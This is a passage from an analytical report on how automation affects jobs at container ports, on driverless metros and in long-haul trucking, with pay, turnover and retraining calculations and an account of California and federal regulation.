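Nacht and Henry report that the number of containers at the two terminals more than doubled. The table sets both hours and containers at 100 in 2015 and is based on the assumption that containers exactly doubled.

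| | 2015 | 2021, as it happened | 2021, if each container still took as much labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containers | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| Paid hours | 100 | 131.5 | 200 |
| Hours per container | 1.00 | 0.66 | 1.00 |

Nacht and Henry compared 131.5 hours with 100 in 2015 and found an increase. Flaming and Burns looked at hours per container, which in effect compares 131.5 with 200 and shows a loss of about a third. Burns told the news service DW that, adjusted for the amount of cargo, automation had reduced employment by 34% to 37% at TraPac and by 37% to 52% at LBCT (Ostrow (2022), in *US dock workers say 'no' to port automation*). The employers' own figures imply a fall of at least 34%.

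The employers' study contains a second measure of the same loss. Nacht and Henry say that the automated terminals processed containers up to twice as fast as the others. Their chart measures speed in containers per hour worked by ILWU members, so a terminal that was twice as fast used half as much ILWU labour per container.

The better comparison depends on where the extra containers came from. UCLA Labor Center's *Automation and the Future of Dockwork* (2024), a report that California commissioned, says the two terminals' share of the ports' traffic doubled from 9% in 2013 to about 18%. Flaming and Burns attributed most of the increase to cargo that would otherwise have gone to the conventional terminals next door. If so, workers at those terminals would have spent more hours on the same containers, and the union's comparison is the right one for the ports as a whole.

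A rough calculation supports this. Traffic at the two ports grew by more than 30% between 2015 and 2021. If the automated terminals' share rose from 9% to 18%, their traffic grew about 2.6-fold, while traffic at the other terminals grew by about 17%. Hours worked at the other terminals grew by 13.9%, so labour per container fell only slightly there, while it fell by about half at the automated terminals.

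The employers reasonably reply that the ports were running out of room. Automated cranes stack containers higher and closer together, and the two automated terminals handled 44% more containers per acre than the others. At times during the pandemic, more than 100 ships waited offshore. Without the automated terminals, some of the cargo might have gone to other ports.

That argument is strongest in 2021, the last year in both studies. Traffic then fell from 20 million twenty-foot container units to about 16.6 million in 2023, according to Martin's *The Continued Degradation of the Discretionary Market* (2024). If every terminal lost 17% of its traffic and used as much labour per container as in 2021, paid hours in 2023 would have been about 9% above their 2015 level at the automated terminals and 5% below it at the others. Automation would have looked better for jobs if the boom had lasted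 longer, and worse if the slump had come earlier. The Congressional Research Service's *Port Automation and Payroll Fraud* also says that changes in trade may override the effect of automation on jobs.

The employers' figure also has two smaller problems. The hours leave out mechanics, so the 31.5% does not include any growth in maintenance work. And TraPac already had automated equipment in 2014, although Nacht and Henry treat 2015 as the last year before automation.

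### Who lost and who gained on the docks

No union dockworker was laid off in 2020 or 2021, according to LAist's *Workers Here At America's Busiest Ports Are Fighting The Robots*. The union's contract guarantees eligible members up to 40 hours' pay a week when they cannot get full-time work, including because of automation. The guarantee lasts until they retire.

The loss fell mainly on the "casuals", who take whatever shifts union members leave. The two ports have more than 10,000 casuals, who can spend years collecting enough hours to join the union. When there is less work, they wait longer. German factories likewise protected existing staff at the expense of newcomers.

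A few dockworkers became something like technicians. Rebecca Schlarb, a former marine clerk, became an automation coordinator at LBCT, where she follows the driverless vehicles and cranes on six screens and sorts out breakdowns, which happen two or three times a shift. The contract that the union and employers agreed in 2023 made this kind of work a recognised job, the "automation clerk", and set minimum staffing for it.

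Schlarb told DW that LBCT would need 138 crane operators and 69 signal workers if it were a conventional terminal, but that automation had reduced this to 14 remote operators, or about seven jobs for every hundred. Schlarb is a union activist, but the crane figures are plausible. Over three shifts, staffing 48 cranes with one operator each would take 144 people, while staffing four consoles would take 12. The union's own estimate that two-thirds of the dock jobs at LBCT have disappeared is harder to accept, because it is well above the highest figure in the study the union paid for.

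The technician pattern should be strongest in mechanics' jobs. In 2008 the union accepted the employers' right to automate. An arbitrator later said that in return it got maintenance and repair work on the new equipment. That secured technical jobs for the union, but few existing dockworkers seem to have moved into them. A labour representative told the UCLA Labor Center that the promise of mechanics' jobs was "empty", because so few people had retrained and qualified. Others described retraining schemes that terminal operators had proposed but never carried out.

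The 2023 contract protects some jobs more directly. It bans the automation of lashing, the heavy work of securing containers on a ship, and requires remote crane operators to work at the port. Waymo's remote assistants, many of whom are in the Philippines, have no such protection.

Automation can be much harder on workers when cargo does not grow as much. The UCLA Labor Center gives the example of a terminal at Port Botany in Sydney, where driverless container carriers arrived in 2014. Within two years, the workforce fell from 436 to 213.

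### The federal review of port automation

*Port Infrastructure* (2024), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), examines automation at the ten largest American container ports. All ten had automated some record-keeping or tracking, for example with gates that read a truck's details, but only four had automated equipment that moves containers.

GAO found too little research on the effects of automation since 2018 to draw broad conclusions, and no data it could use. Its findings on jobs therefore come from interviews with 34 organisations, including 25 ports or terminal operators and only two unions.

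A few of those interviewed said automation had reduced the number of workers, especially at terminal gates. A few others said it had let them expand and keep at least as many people as before. At some gates, clerks who used to work out in the traffic, writing down each truck's details, now check them on a screen in an office. Some employers said they needed more people with computing and mechanical skills, and a few said they were training their own staff for those jobs.

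These answers are compatible with both of the 2022 studies. Work can increase at a terminal that automates and doubles its traffic, and decrease at one that automates its gates while traffic stays the same. GAO's review is useful mainly as a reason not to treat either study as the national pattern.

### Driverless trains

The Paris metro had an easier problem than the ports because it could reassign its drivers. In 2011 and 2012 the public operator, RATP, converted Line 1 to driverless trains while keeping the line open. Automatic equipment already did much of the accelerating and braking, so drivers mostly watched the platform, worked the doors and dealt with faults. RATP installed doors along the platform edges and moved train supervision to a control centre.

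Some of Line 1's drivers moved into supervisory jobs and others went to drive on other lines. RATP ran more than a dozen lines in the same city that still needed drivers. As in the mines, though, a driver who moved to another line took a vacancy that a newcomer could have had. RATP has since automated Line 4 as well, so drivers have fewer lines to move to.

A driverless metro can still have staff on every train. On London's Docklands Light Railway, each train carries an attendant who works the doors, checks tickets and can drive if necessary. Trains on Paris Line 1 use similar driving technology but carry no staff, so only the Paris arrangement removes a job from each train. Likewise, an Aurora truck with an observer still has a worker aboard, though freight carriers have less reason to keep one there because they have no tickets to check.

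Rio Tinto's ore trains are an example of how drivers can keep their jobs but lose useful work. The company has automated most of its long-distance railway in the Pilbara and aims to avoid forced redundancies. The Mining and Energy Union says that drivers now sit in remote depots with little to do except wait for a train that needs resetting. It also says workers suspect managers of using disciplinary procedures to push people out without redundancy pay. The union is one side in a dispute, but it describes a risk that a count of dismissals would miss.

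### How highway trucking differs

Several conditions helped drivers in these cases, and long-haul trucking has few of them.

| | Pilbara mines | Los Angeles and Long Beach | Paris Line 1 | Long-haul trucking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | A few large companies with several mines each | Many terminals that share one pool of union workers | One operator for the whole network | Many carriers, and drivers who own their trucks |
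| Place | Private roads | Fenced terminals | Closed track | Public highways |
| Protection | Company promises | A union contract with guaranteed pay | A public employer | A union contract for some drivers, none for most |
| Other work | Excavators, bulldozers, trucks at other mines | Ship cranes, lashing, repairs | Driving on other lines | Local driving and hub work, often for another company |

Having one employer matters because the firm that saves money on drivers can also offer them other work. In trucking, as in factories, the people who lose their jobs may work for a competitor of the firm that automated, and that competitor has neither the savings nor the new jobs. Owner-operators have no employer to promise them another job.

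Closed sites made automation easier but did less to help drivers. A mine can require every vehicle to log on to its system and a highway cannot, so automation should spread more slowly on public roads, giving drivers more time. Open roads do not guarantee many control-room jobs, however, since Waymo already has fewer remote assistants per vehicle on city streets than Rio Tinto has controllers per truck.

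Growth will be the hardest condition for trucking to match. Because labour per container fell by 34%, the automated terminals needed 52% more containers to keep their paid hours level, and they got more than twice as many, partly by taking cargo from their neighbours. One trucking company can also take freight from its competitors, but the industry as a whole has far less room to grow. Taylor and Waschik expected driverless trucks to increase its freight by only about 8%.

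## Whether truck drivers can move into the new jobs

A driver who loses a highway job can take one of the new jobs only if an employer offers it, the driver can learn the work, and the pay and location are acceptable. But if driving jobs disappear slowly enough, few drivers may have to change occupations, because many retire or quit every year anyway.

### The drivers most at risk

For *Driverless?* (2018), Viscelli interviewed developers, carriers, drivers and union officials, then compared six ways of using self-driving trucks. He judged transfer hubs the most likely to spread if governments did not intervene. The drivers most at risk would then be those at large carriers who do little besides highway driving.

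No survey counts these drivers, so Viscelli estimated most of the numbers from carriers' revenue. For example, 86 large carriers took in about $30.5 billion from full truckloads of unrefrigerated freight. Carriers that specialised in this freight took in about $174,000 per driver, which implies that the 86 carriers had about 175,000 drivers hauling it. Refrigerated freight adds another 36,000 drivers.

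The table uses pay, turnover and age figures from 2014 to 2017. Turnover is the number of drivers who leave a carrier in a year, as a percentage of its driving jobs.

| Long-haul work | Jobs at risk | Average annual pay | Turnover | Median age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full truckload | 211,000 | $46,641 to $53,690 | 95% at large carriers | 46 |
| Less-than-truckload | 51,000 | $69,208 | 7% | 49 |
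| Parcel | 32,000 | $59,660 | Low | – |
| Total | 294,000 | | | |

The 83,000 less-than-truckload and parcel jobs are among the best in trucking. Many of the drivers in these jobs belong to the Teamsters, and they tend to stay for years. Full-truckload jobs pay less and often keep drivers away from home for weeks at a time.

The less-than-truckload figure is uncertain. Viscelli assumed that 40% of these carriers' drivers work on the highway, but the share at individual carriers ranged from about 20% to 45%. At 20%, only about 25,000 jobs would be at risk. The parcel figure is a count of tractors, so it is too low if two drivers share a tractor on different shifts.

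The total of 294,000 also leaves out drivers at small carriers. Viscelli thought these carriers would struggle to buy driverless trucks and expected them to cut wages to compete. Their drivers could therefore lose income, much as Dutch workers did when their employers' competitors bought robots.

Viscelli expected the freight business to create many local jobs, perhaps more than it lost. He projected at least 100,000 jobs at transfer hubs and strong growth in deliveries to shops and homes. Displaced drivers may be able to take the delivery jobs, but much of that growth would come from online shopping and would happen even without driverless trucks.

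### What has changed since 2018

Driverless trucks have arrived more slowly than in Viscelli's most aggressive timetable, which had several thousand on the road between 2025 and 2028. Aurora's target for the end of 2026 is just over 200 trucks without observers. Viscelli thought a significant effect on jobs was unlikely before 2028, and he did not treat the timetable as a forecast.

Among the developers in the study, Uber closed its truck programme in 2018, Starsky Robotics shut down in 2020, and Embark shut down in 2023. Drivers who retrain for one developer's technology therefore risk that developer closing, a risk that factory workers who learned to repair a common make of robot did not take.

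Some of the best-paid jobs disappeared for other reasons. Yellow, a large unionised less-than-truckload carrier that Viscelli knew as YRC, had about 30,000 employees when it closed in 2023.

Heavy-truck driving as a whole has kept growing. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Heavy and Tractor-trailer Truck Drivers* lists 2,235,100 jobs in 2024, with median pay of $57,440. The Bureau expects 89,300 more jobs by 2034, so it evidently does not expect driverless trucks to replace many drivers by then.

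### Who would retrain the drivers

Truckload carriers already train many of their drivers, but under conditions that do not suit a technical career. Viscelli cites research on more than 5,000 drivers hired by one large carrier, which had trained 73% of them in its own driving schools. Half of all the drivers left within 27 weeks, and three-quarters within 72.

Many of those who stayed longer left just after a year, when the carrier forgave their training debt. The researchers thought the carrier would be unprofitable without these training contracts. A carrier that needs such contracts to make a profit has little reason to pay for a longer course in sensor repair, especially if it can hire someone who already has the skills.

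Owner-operators have no employer to retrain them. They made up about 35% of long-haul drivers in a 2010 survey of 1,265 people at truck stops, all with at least a year's experience. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that only 7% of all heavy-truck drivers were self-employed in 2024. That figure is lower partly because it includes local drivers, who are more often employees.

Many owner-operators work for a single carrier under contract and lease the truck from it. Viscelli thought carriers often called these drivers independent when the law should treat them as employees. If the carrier ends the contract, the driver loses the work but may still owe money on the truck.

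Even a carrier that wants to keep its drivers may not have the new jobs to offer them. Aurora employs its own remote assistants, and a carrier can pay an outside garage to repair the sensors. The carrier saves the drivers' wages, but other companies hire many of the new workers and have no obligation to the drivers.

Highway drivers at less-than-truckload carriers have better prospects because these carriers also employ local drivers. Viscelli thought some highway drivers could move to local routes, and noted that unionised drivers would have more say in how this happened. Drivers who moved would keep their employer and still drive, but they would not become technicians.

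### From driving to diagnostic work

Truck drivers usually have a high school diploma. Community college courses for the commercial licence last three to six months, and new drivers then spend several weeks on the road with an experienced driver. They learn to inspect a truck, secure its load and report serious mechanical problems, but not to diagnose faults in sensors or computers.

An experienced driver could learn pre-trip inspection quickly. Drivers could also move into remote assistance, but Aurora accepts applicants with an ordinary driving licence, so millions of other people could also apply. The technician jobs have fewer qualified applicants, but most drivers would need much more training to get one.

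Few truck drivers could move into existing repair jobs. The United States had 319,900 bus and truck mechanics and diesel specialists in 2024, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects 7,800 more by 2034. It projects 26,500 openings a year, mostly to replace people who leave. If former truck drivers filled one opening in ten, about 2,650 a year would become mechanics, or fewer than 1% of the drivers Viscelli counted as at risk.

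The Bureau expects the number of people who install and repair electronic equipment in vehicles to fall from 10,300 to 8,900. That forecast could be too low if driverless trucks spread quickly, since each truck carries many sensors. But the occupation is so small that even doubling it would create few openings for drivers.

In 2019, the self-driving truck developer TuSimple and Pima Community College in Tucson, Arizona, created the best-known retraining programme, a certificate for truck drivers. It prepared them to supervise self-driving trucks on the road and to help operate them from a control centre. These jobs were closer to driving than to repair, so drivers had less to learn than they would in a mechanic's course.

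TuSimple, the certificate's main sponsor, started to wind down its American operations in late 2023. The certificate shows that a college can build a course on what drivers already know, but its sponsor has left the market, so it is poor evidence that drivers can make a lasting career of the new work. Supervising trucks from the cab is also the job that developers most want to eliminate.

Aurora's technician apprenticeship in Dallas leads to more lasting work. Judging whether it helps displaced drivers would require knowing how many apprentices used to drive trucks, and how their later pay compared with that of similar drivers who did not enrol. If most apprentices are young people new to the industry, the programme will produce technicians without supporting the claim that displaced drivers move into the new jobs.

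Another obstacle is that a driver with a family may be unable to give up months of pay to take a course, even a free one. Viscelli therefore recommended paid apprenticeships and work-sharing schemes. Under work-sharing, drivers work fewer hours while they train, and unemployment insurance replaces part of their lost pay.

### Where drivers live

Long-haul drivers can live far from their employer because they sleep in the truck. Viscelli found that many experienced truckload drivers live in rural areas, where other well-paid work is scarce. Hubs will mostly be beside highways on the edges of large cities, and workers will have to commute to them for every shift.

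For example, a driver who lives 120 miles from the depot and goes home every two weeks commutes 240 miles in that time. If the driver took a job at a hub in the same place and worked ten shifts every two weeks, they would have to commute 2,400 miles or move house.

Control-room jobs are even more concentrated. Aurora's are in only two cities, and the work could move abroad, as half of Waymo's has.

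Developers such as Torc point out that local driving would let drivers sleep at home. That would be an improvement for anyone who lives near a hub, but it could also lower pay. Viscelli thought several million people had trained to drive tractor-trailers and then left the industry, many because of its working conditions. Some might return for a job that let them go home every night, and carriers would no longer have to pay extra for weeks on the road.

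### What local driving pays

Viscelli's warning that local jobs could pay half as much applies to the best-paid drivers who move to the worst-paid local work. The table uses his figures to compare several possible moves.

| Old job | New job | Old pay | New pay | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less-than-truckload, highway | Local route for the same kind of carrier | $69,208 | about $59,600 | −14% |
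| Less-than-truckload, highway | Delivery van | $69,208 | $35,610 | −49% |
| Full truckload, unrefrigerated | Delivery van | $46,641 | $35,610 | −24% |
| Full truckload, unrefrigerated | Port trucking as a contractor | $46,641 | $28,783 | −38% |

The gap was similar in May 2024, when light-truck drivers earned a median of $44,140, or 23% less than heavy-truck drivers, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Drivers who also sell goods along their delivery routes earned a median of $37,130. But local delivery jobs are plentiful, with about 171,400 openings a year.

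Viscelli expected hub driving to resemble port trucking, in which drivers take containers to and from ships. In seven surveys of more than 2,000 port truckers, over 80% were contractors, and the average working week was 59 hours. A contractor who earned $28,783 a year and worked those hours every week made about $9.40 an hour before tax.

The comparison is plausible because both jobs involve short trips and long waits. Carriers pay most long-haul drivers by the mile or by the load, and only 4% of those in the truck-stop survey earned a salary or an hourly wage. If driverless trucks take over the highway driving, much of the remaining work will be waiting and loading, which mileage pay doesn't cover.

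But pay at ports is also low partly because carriers use contractors. California's Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that a worker is an employee unless the company can prove otherwise, and the state later wrote this test into law. Hub drivers in California therefore have a better chance of being classified as employees. Texas, where Aurora and Kodiak run most of their driverless trucks, has no equivalent law.

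Leaving trucking altogether could also mean lower pay. In 2014–2018, truck drivers earned 28.9% more a week than other workers with a high school education, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Black and Hispanic men could face disproportionate job loss*. Much of the difference came from longer hours, since their hourly pay was only 11.2% higher. Over a third of truck drivers were Black or Hispanic men, who in other jobs generally earn less than white men.

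### The case that few drivers will need a new occupation

Retirement could greatly reduce the number of drivers who need new jobs. Half of less-than-truckload drivers were at least 49 in 2017, so half of that group will be 64 or older by 2032, and many of these drivers retire early. Private-fleet drivers, who haul goods for the retailer or other company that employs them, had a median age of 57. A driver who plans to retire in three years needs work until then more than a technician's certificate.

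The US Department of Transportation was similarly reassuring. In a 2021 report to Congress, it said that automation would most affect long-haul drivers, particularly at carriers that move other companies' freight, but that most forecasters did not expect widespread adoption soon, according to FleetOwner's *FMCSA driverless truck message stokes workforce fear*. A companion study used an early version of Taylor and Waschik's economic model. It predicted layoffs only if adoption was fast, in which case about 11,000 drivers, or 1.7% of the long-haul workforce, would lose their jobs, according to Highways News.

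This appears to be the 1.7% that Seger used to argue that driving jobs would disappear slowly. But it includes only layoffs, and many more jobs would disappear as drivers retired or quit.

The percentage also looks smaller because it compares layoffs with the number of drivers there would have been without automation. In their later version, Taylor and Waschik put the peak at just under 10,000 layoffs a year, or 1.4% of that number. By then, driverless trucks would already have replaced more than half of those drivers, so the layoffs would be at least 3% of the people still driving.

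The companion study also predicted that the economy would have 26,400 to 35,100 more jobs and that each American worker would earn up to $267 more a year. But a driver who went from median heavy-truck pay to median light-truck pay would lose $13,300 a year, about 50 times that gain.

The American Trucking Associations, which represents carriers, has reported driver shortages almost every year since 2005, including one of 50,000 in 2017. If carriers cannot find enough drivers, a displaced driver should be able to find another driving job. Viscelli doubted that the shortage was real, since more than 10 million people held a commercial licence and about 3 million trucks required one. He thought carriers' main problem was keeping drivers, because pay and conditions were poor.

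Even if the driver shortage is real, it may not help displaced drivers for long, because many of the vacancies are in long-haul truckload driving, the work that driverless trucks would take over first.

### How fast automation would have to be

Turnover at trucking companies can be high even when few drivers leave the occupation. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts people as leaving an occupation only when they move to a different one or stop working. A driver who quits one carrier to drive for another adds to both carriers' turnover but does not change the number of people looking for driving jobs.

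The Bureau expects about 237,600 openings a year for heavy-truck drivers, of which only about 8,900 come from growth. The other 228,700 arise because drivers leave, at a rate of about 10% a year. Taylor and Waschik used a similar rate, 10.5%, for long-haul drivers.

A single carrier's turnover rate can also overstate how many drivers it would lose if it stopped hiring. Suppose a carrier has 100 driving jobs. Long-serving drivers hold 60 of them, and three of those drivers leave each year. The other 40 jobs change hands an average of 2.3 times a year. That makes 95 departures, or 95% turnover. But if the carrier stopped hiring, it would lose only about 43 drivers in the first year, and nearly all the remaining drivers would be people who wanted to stay.

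If a share *d* of drivers leaves the occupation each year and carriers hire no replacements, the share of jobs still filled after *t* years is:

(1 − *d*)^*t*

If driving jobs disappear no faster than this, carriers don't have to lay anyone off. The table shows the shortest time in which half or 80% of the jobs could disappear without layoffs.

| Share of drivers who leave each year | Half the jobs | 80% of the jobs |
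|---|---|---|
| 10.5%, as in Taylor and Waschik's model | 6 years | 15 years |
| 7%, the turnover at less-than-truckload carriers | 10 years | 22 years |
| 5%, if mainly long-serving drivers remain | 14 years | 31 years |

The lower rates matter because newcomers are the most likely to quit. Once carriers stop hiring, fewer newcomers remain, and the departure rate could fall well below 10.5%. Retirement pushes the rate up as the remaining drivers age.

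The same arithmetic gives a limit on the number of trucks. If each driverless truck replaces two drivers, then:

most trucks a year without layoffs = long-haul drivers × *d* ÷ 2

With 540,000 long-haul drivers and a departure rate of 10.5%, the limit is about 28,000 trucks a year. That is 28 times the rate at which Roush hopes to be equipping Aurora's trucks by the end of 2026. But it is only about 14% of the roughly 200,000 heavy trucks Americans buy each year, so truck makers could eventually exceed the limit.

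For example, suppose developers add 1,000 driverless trucks in 2027 and double the number they add each year. In 2031 they would add 16,000 trucks and replace 32,000 drivers, but about 54,000 drivers would leave anyway. In 2032 they would add 32,000 trucks and replace 64,000 drivers, but only about 50,000 would leave, so layoffs would begin just a year after departures had more than covered the lost jobs.

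Drivers in the best jobs could face layoffs much sooner because so few of them leave. If 7% of the 83,000 less-than-truckload and parcel drivers leave each year, adding about 2,900 driverless trucks a year in that part of the industry would eliminate jobs faster than drivers leave. These carriers also run the regular routes between terminals that suit driverless trucks best.

Moving highway drivers to local routes would help carriers avoid layoffs. Suppose a less-than-truckload carrier has 40 highway drivers and 60 local ones, and 7% of all its drivers leave each year. If it hires nobody and fills local vacancies with highway drivers, it will have about 60 drivers left after seven years. It could automate all its highway work in that time without a layoff, although by Viscelli's figures the drivers who moved would take a pay cut of about 14%.

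All these calculations leave out where drivers live. A vacancy in Ohio is little help to a driver in west Texas. The first driverless routes are all in the southern states, so layoffs could begin there while carriers elsewhere still have more vacancies than applicants.

### California's permits and the Teamsters' lawsuit

California banned tests of self-driving vehicles weighing more than 10,000 pounds until 28 April 2026, when its Department of Motor Vehicles changed the rules. According to Popa, the permits it then gave Aurora and Kodiak require a safety driver to stay behind the wheel and bar the trucks from roads with a speed limit of 25 miles an hour or less, except on a direct route between destinations.

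The permits therefore do not yet remove any driving jobs, but they allow the companies to gain the experience they need to run trucks without drivers. Both companies previously had to test their trucks in other states. Kodiak's chief executive, Don Burnette, called the new rules "a major unlock for freight innovation" (Lockridge, 2026, *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules*).

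On 5 August, the Teamsters asked a court in Alameda County to repeal the rules on procedural grounds. They say the department avoided a requirement to study and publish the economic effects of driverless heavy trucks, and did not properly consider the danger to other road users.

If the union wins its lawsuit, the state may have to study how many drivers would lose work and what would happen to them. The jobs argument would matter more in that study than it does in the lawsuit. But the department could probably adopt similar rules again after the study, and the study would not oblige anyone to retrain a driver.

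### Keeping a person on board

Unions have also tried to require a person in every truck. California's legislature passed such a bill in 2023 and another in 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both. Supporters argued that a trained person could deal with emergencies and that the rule would protect jobs. Newsom thought state regulators already had the powers to keep the trucks safe.

The industry already disagreed about what would happen to drivers' jobs when GAO consulted it for a 2019 report. Groups representing drivers predicted that trucks would always have an operator on board, for difficult driving and other tasks, and that the number of jobs would not change much. Others expected trucks to drive themselves on highways, which would reduce the number of long-haul drivers and perhaps their wages.

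Keeping a person on board would preserve many jobs but might make them worse. Viscelli considered an arrangement in which the driver sleeps while the truck covers the highway. On a typical 500-mile load, the driver might spend several hours collecting the freight, get about nine hours in the bunk, and then have to wake up to deliver it. Nine hours is less than the 10-hour break federal rules require.

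According to Viscelli, long-haul drivers often work 80 hours a week already. He feared that competition would push them to keep the truck moving almost constantly. He thought the arrangement could still suit highly paid specialists, such as those who haul vehicles or heavy equipment. For most freight he preferred human-led platoons, because the lead driver would have a skilled job and could deal with breakdowns.

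### Federal rules

Developers want one set of rules for the whole country. If a truck could run without a driver in Arizona but needed one in California, the carrier would have to station drivers at the state line. The AMERICA DRIVES Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025, proposed to let driverless trucks carry freight between states under federal rules.

In September 2026, the Department of Transportation published a national strategy for automated vehicles that runs to 2030. Its aims include safety standards, changes to regulations written for human drivers, and easier travel between states, according to Heavy Duty Trucking. The Teamsters have reason to resist national rules that override state laws, because they have had more success in California's legislature than in Washington.

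A single national market could also leave drivers less time to retire or move to other work. State-by-state approval slows adoption, while one federal decision could open most of the country to driverless trucks at once. The companies reply that delay keeps freight more expensive and postpones any safety benefits.

### Notice and retraining

Federal law gives displaced drivers little beyond advance notice. The Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act requires employers with at least 100 employees to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, but it does not require them to retrain anyone. It also does not cover drivers who work as contractors, even if they drive for only one carrier.

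Sixty days' notice is far too little time for a driver to train as a mechanic. Viscelli recommended a longer notice period that would also cover contractors, and a rule giving existing drivers first consideration for new jobs and training. That rule would help most if it also applied to developers of self-driving trucks such as Aurora, since a carrier cannot offer its drivers jobs at another company.

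Federal agencies have mostly studied the problem. GAO recommended that the Department of Labor consult companies, drivers' groups and training schools about how to respond to automated trucking. It marked the recommendation as implemented after the department took part in a public event in 2019 and contributed to the 2021 report to Congress. *Autonomous Trucks at a Crossroads*, a policy brief for California from the University of California Institute of Transportation Studies, still listed "job loss without retraining or re-employment" as a possible outcome.

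Viscelli proposed taxing every mile a driverless truck travels and using the money for retraining and early retirement. He did not suggest a rate. At five cents a mile, a truck that lasts a million miles would raise $50,000, or $25,000 for each of the two drivers it replaces. Carriers could object that the tax would add about 6% to the $0.85 a mile that Aurora hopes to charge, and that other industries do not pay such a tax when they buy machines.

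Drivers would need the $50,000 when they lost their jobs, but the tax would take more than four and a half years to raise it, even from a truck that drove as much as Aurora's busiest. The government would have to lend money to the fund at the start, or begin the tax while most driverless trucks were still replacing drivers who had chosen to leave.
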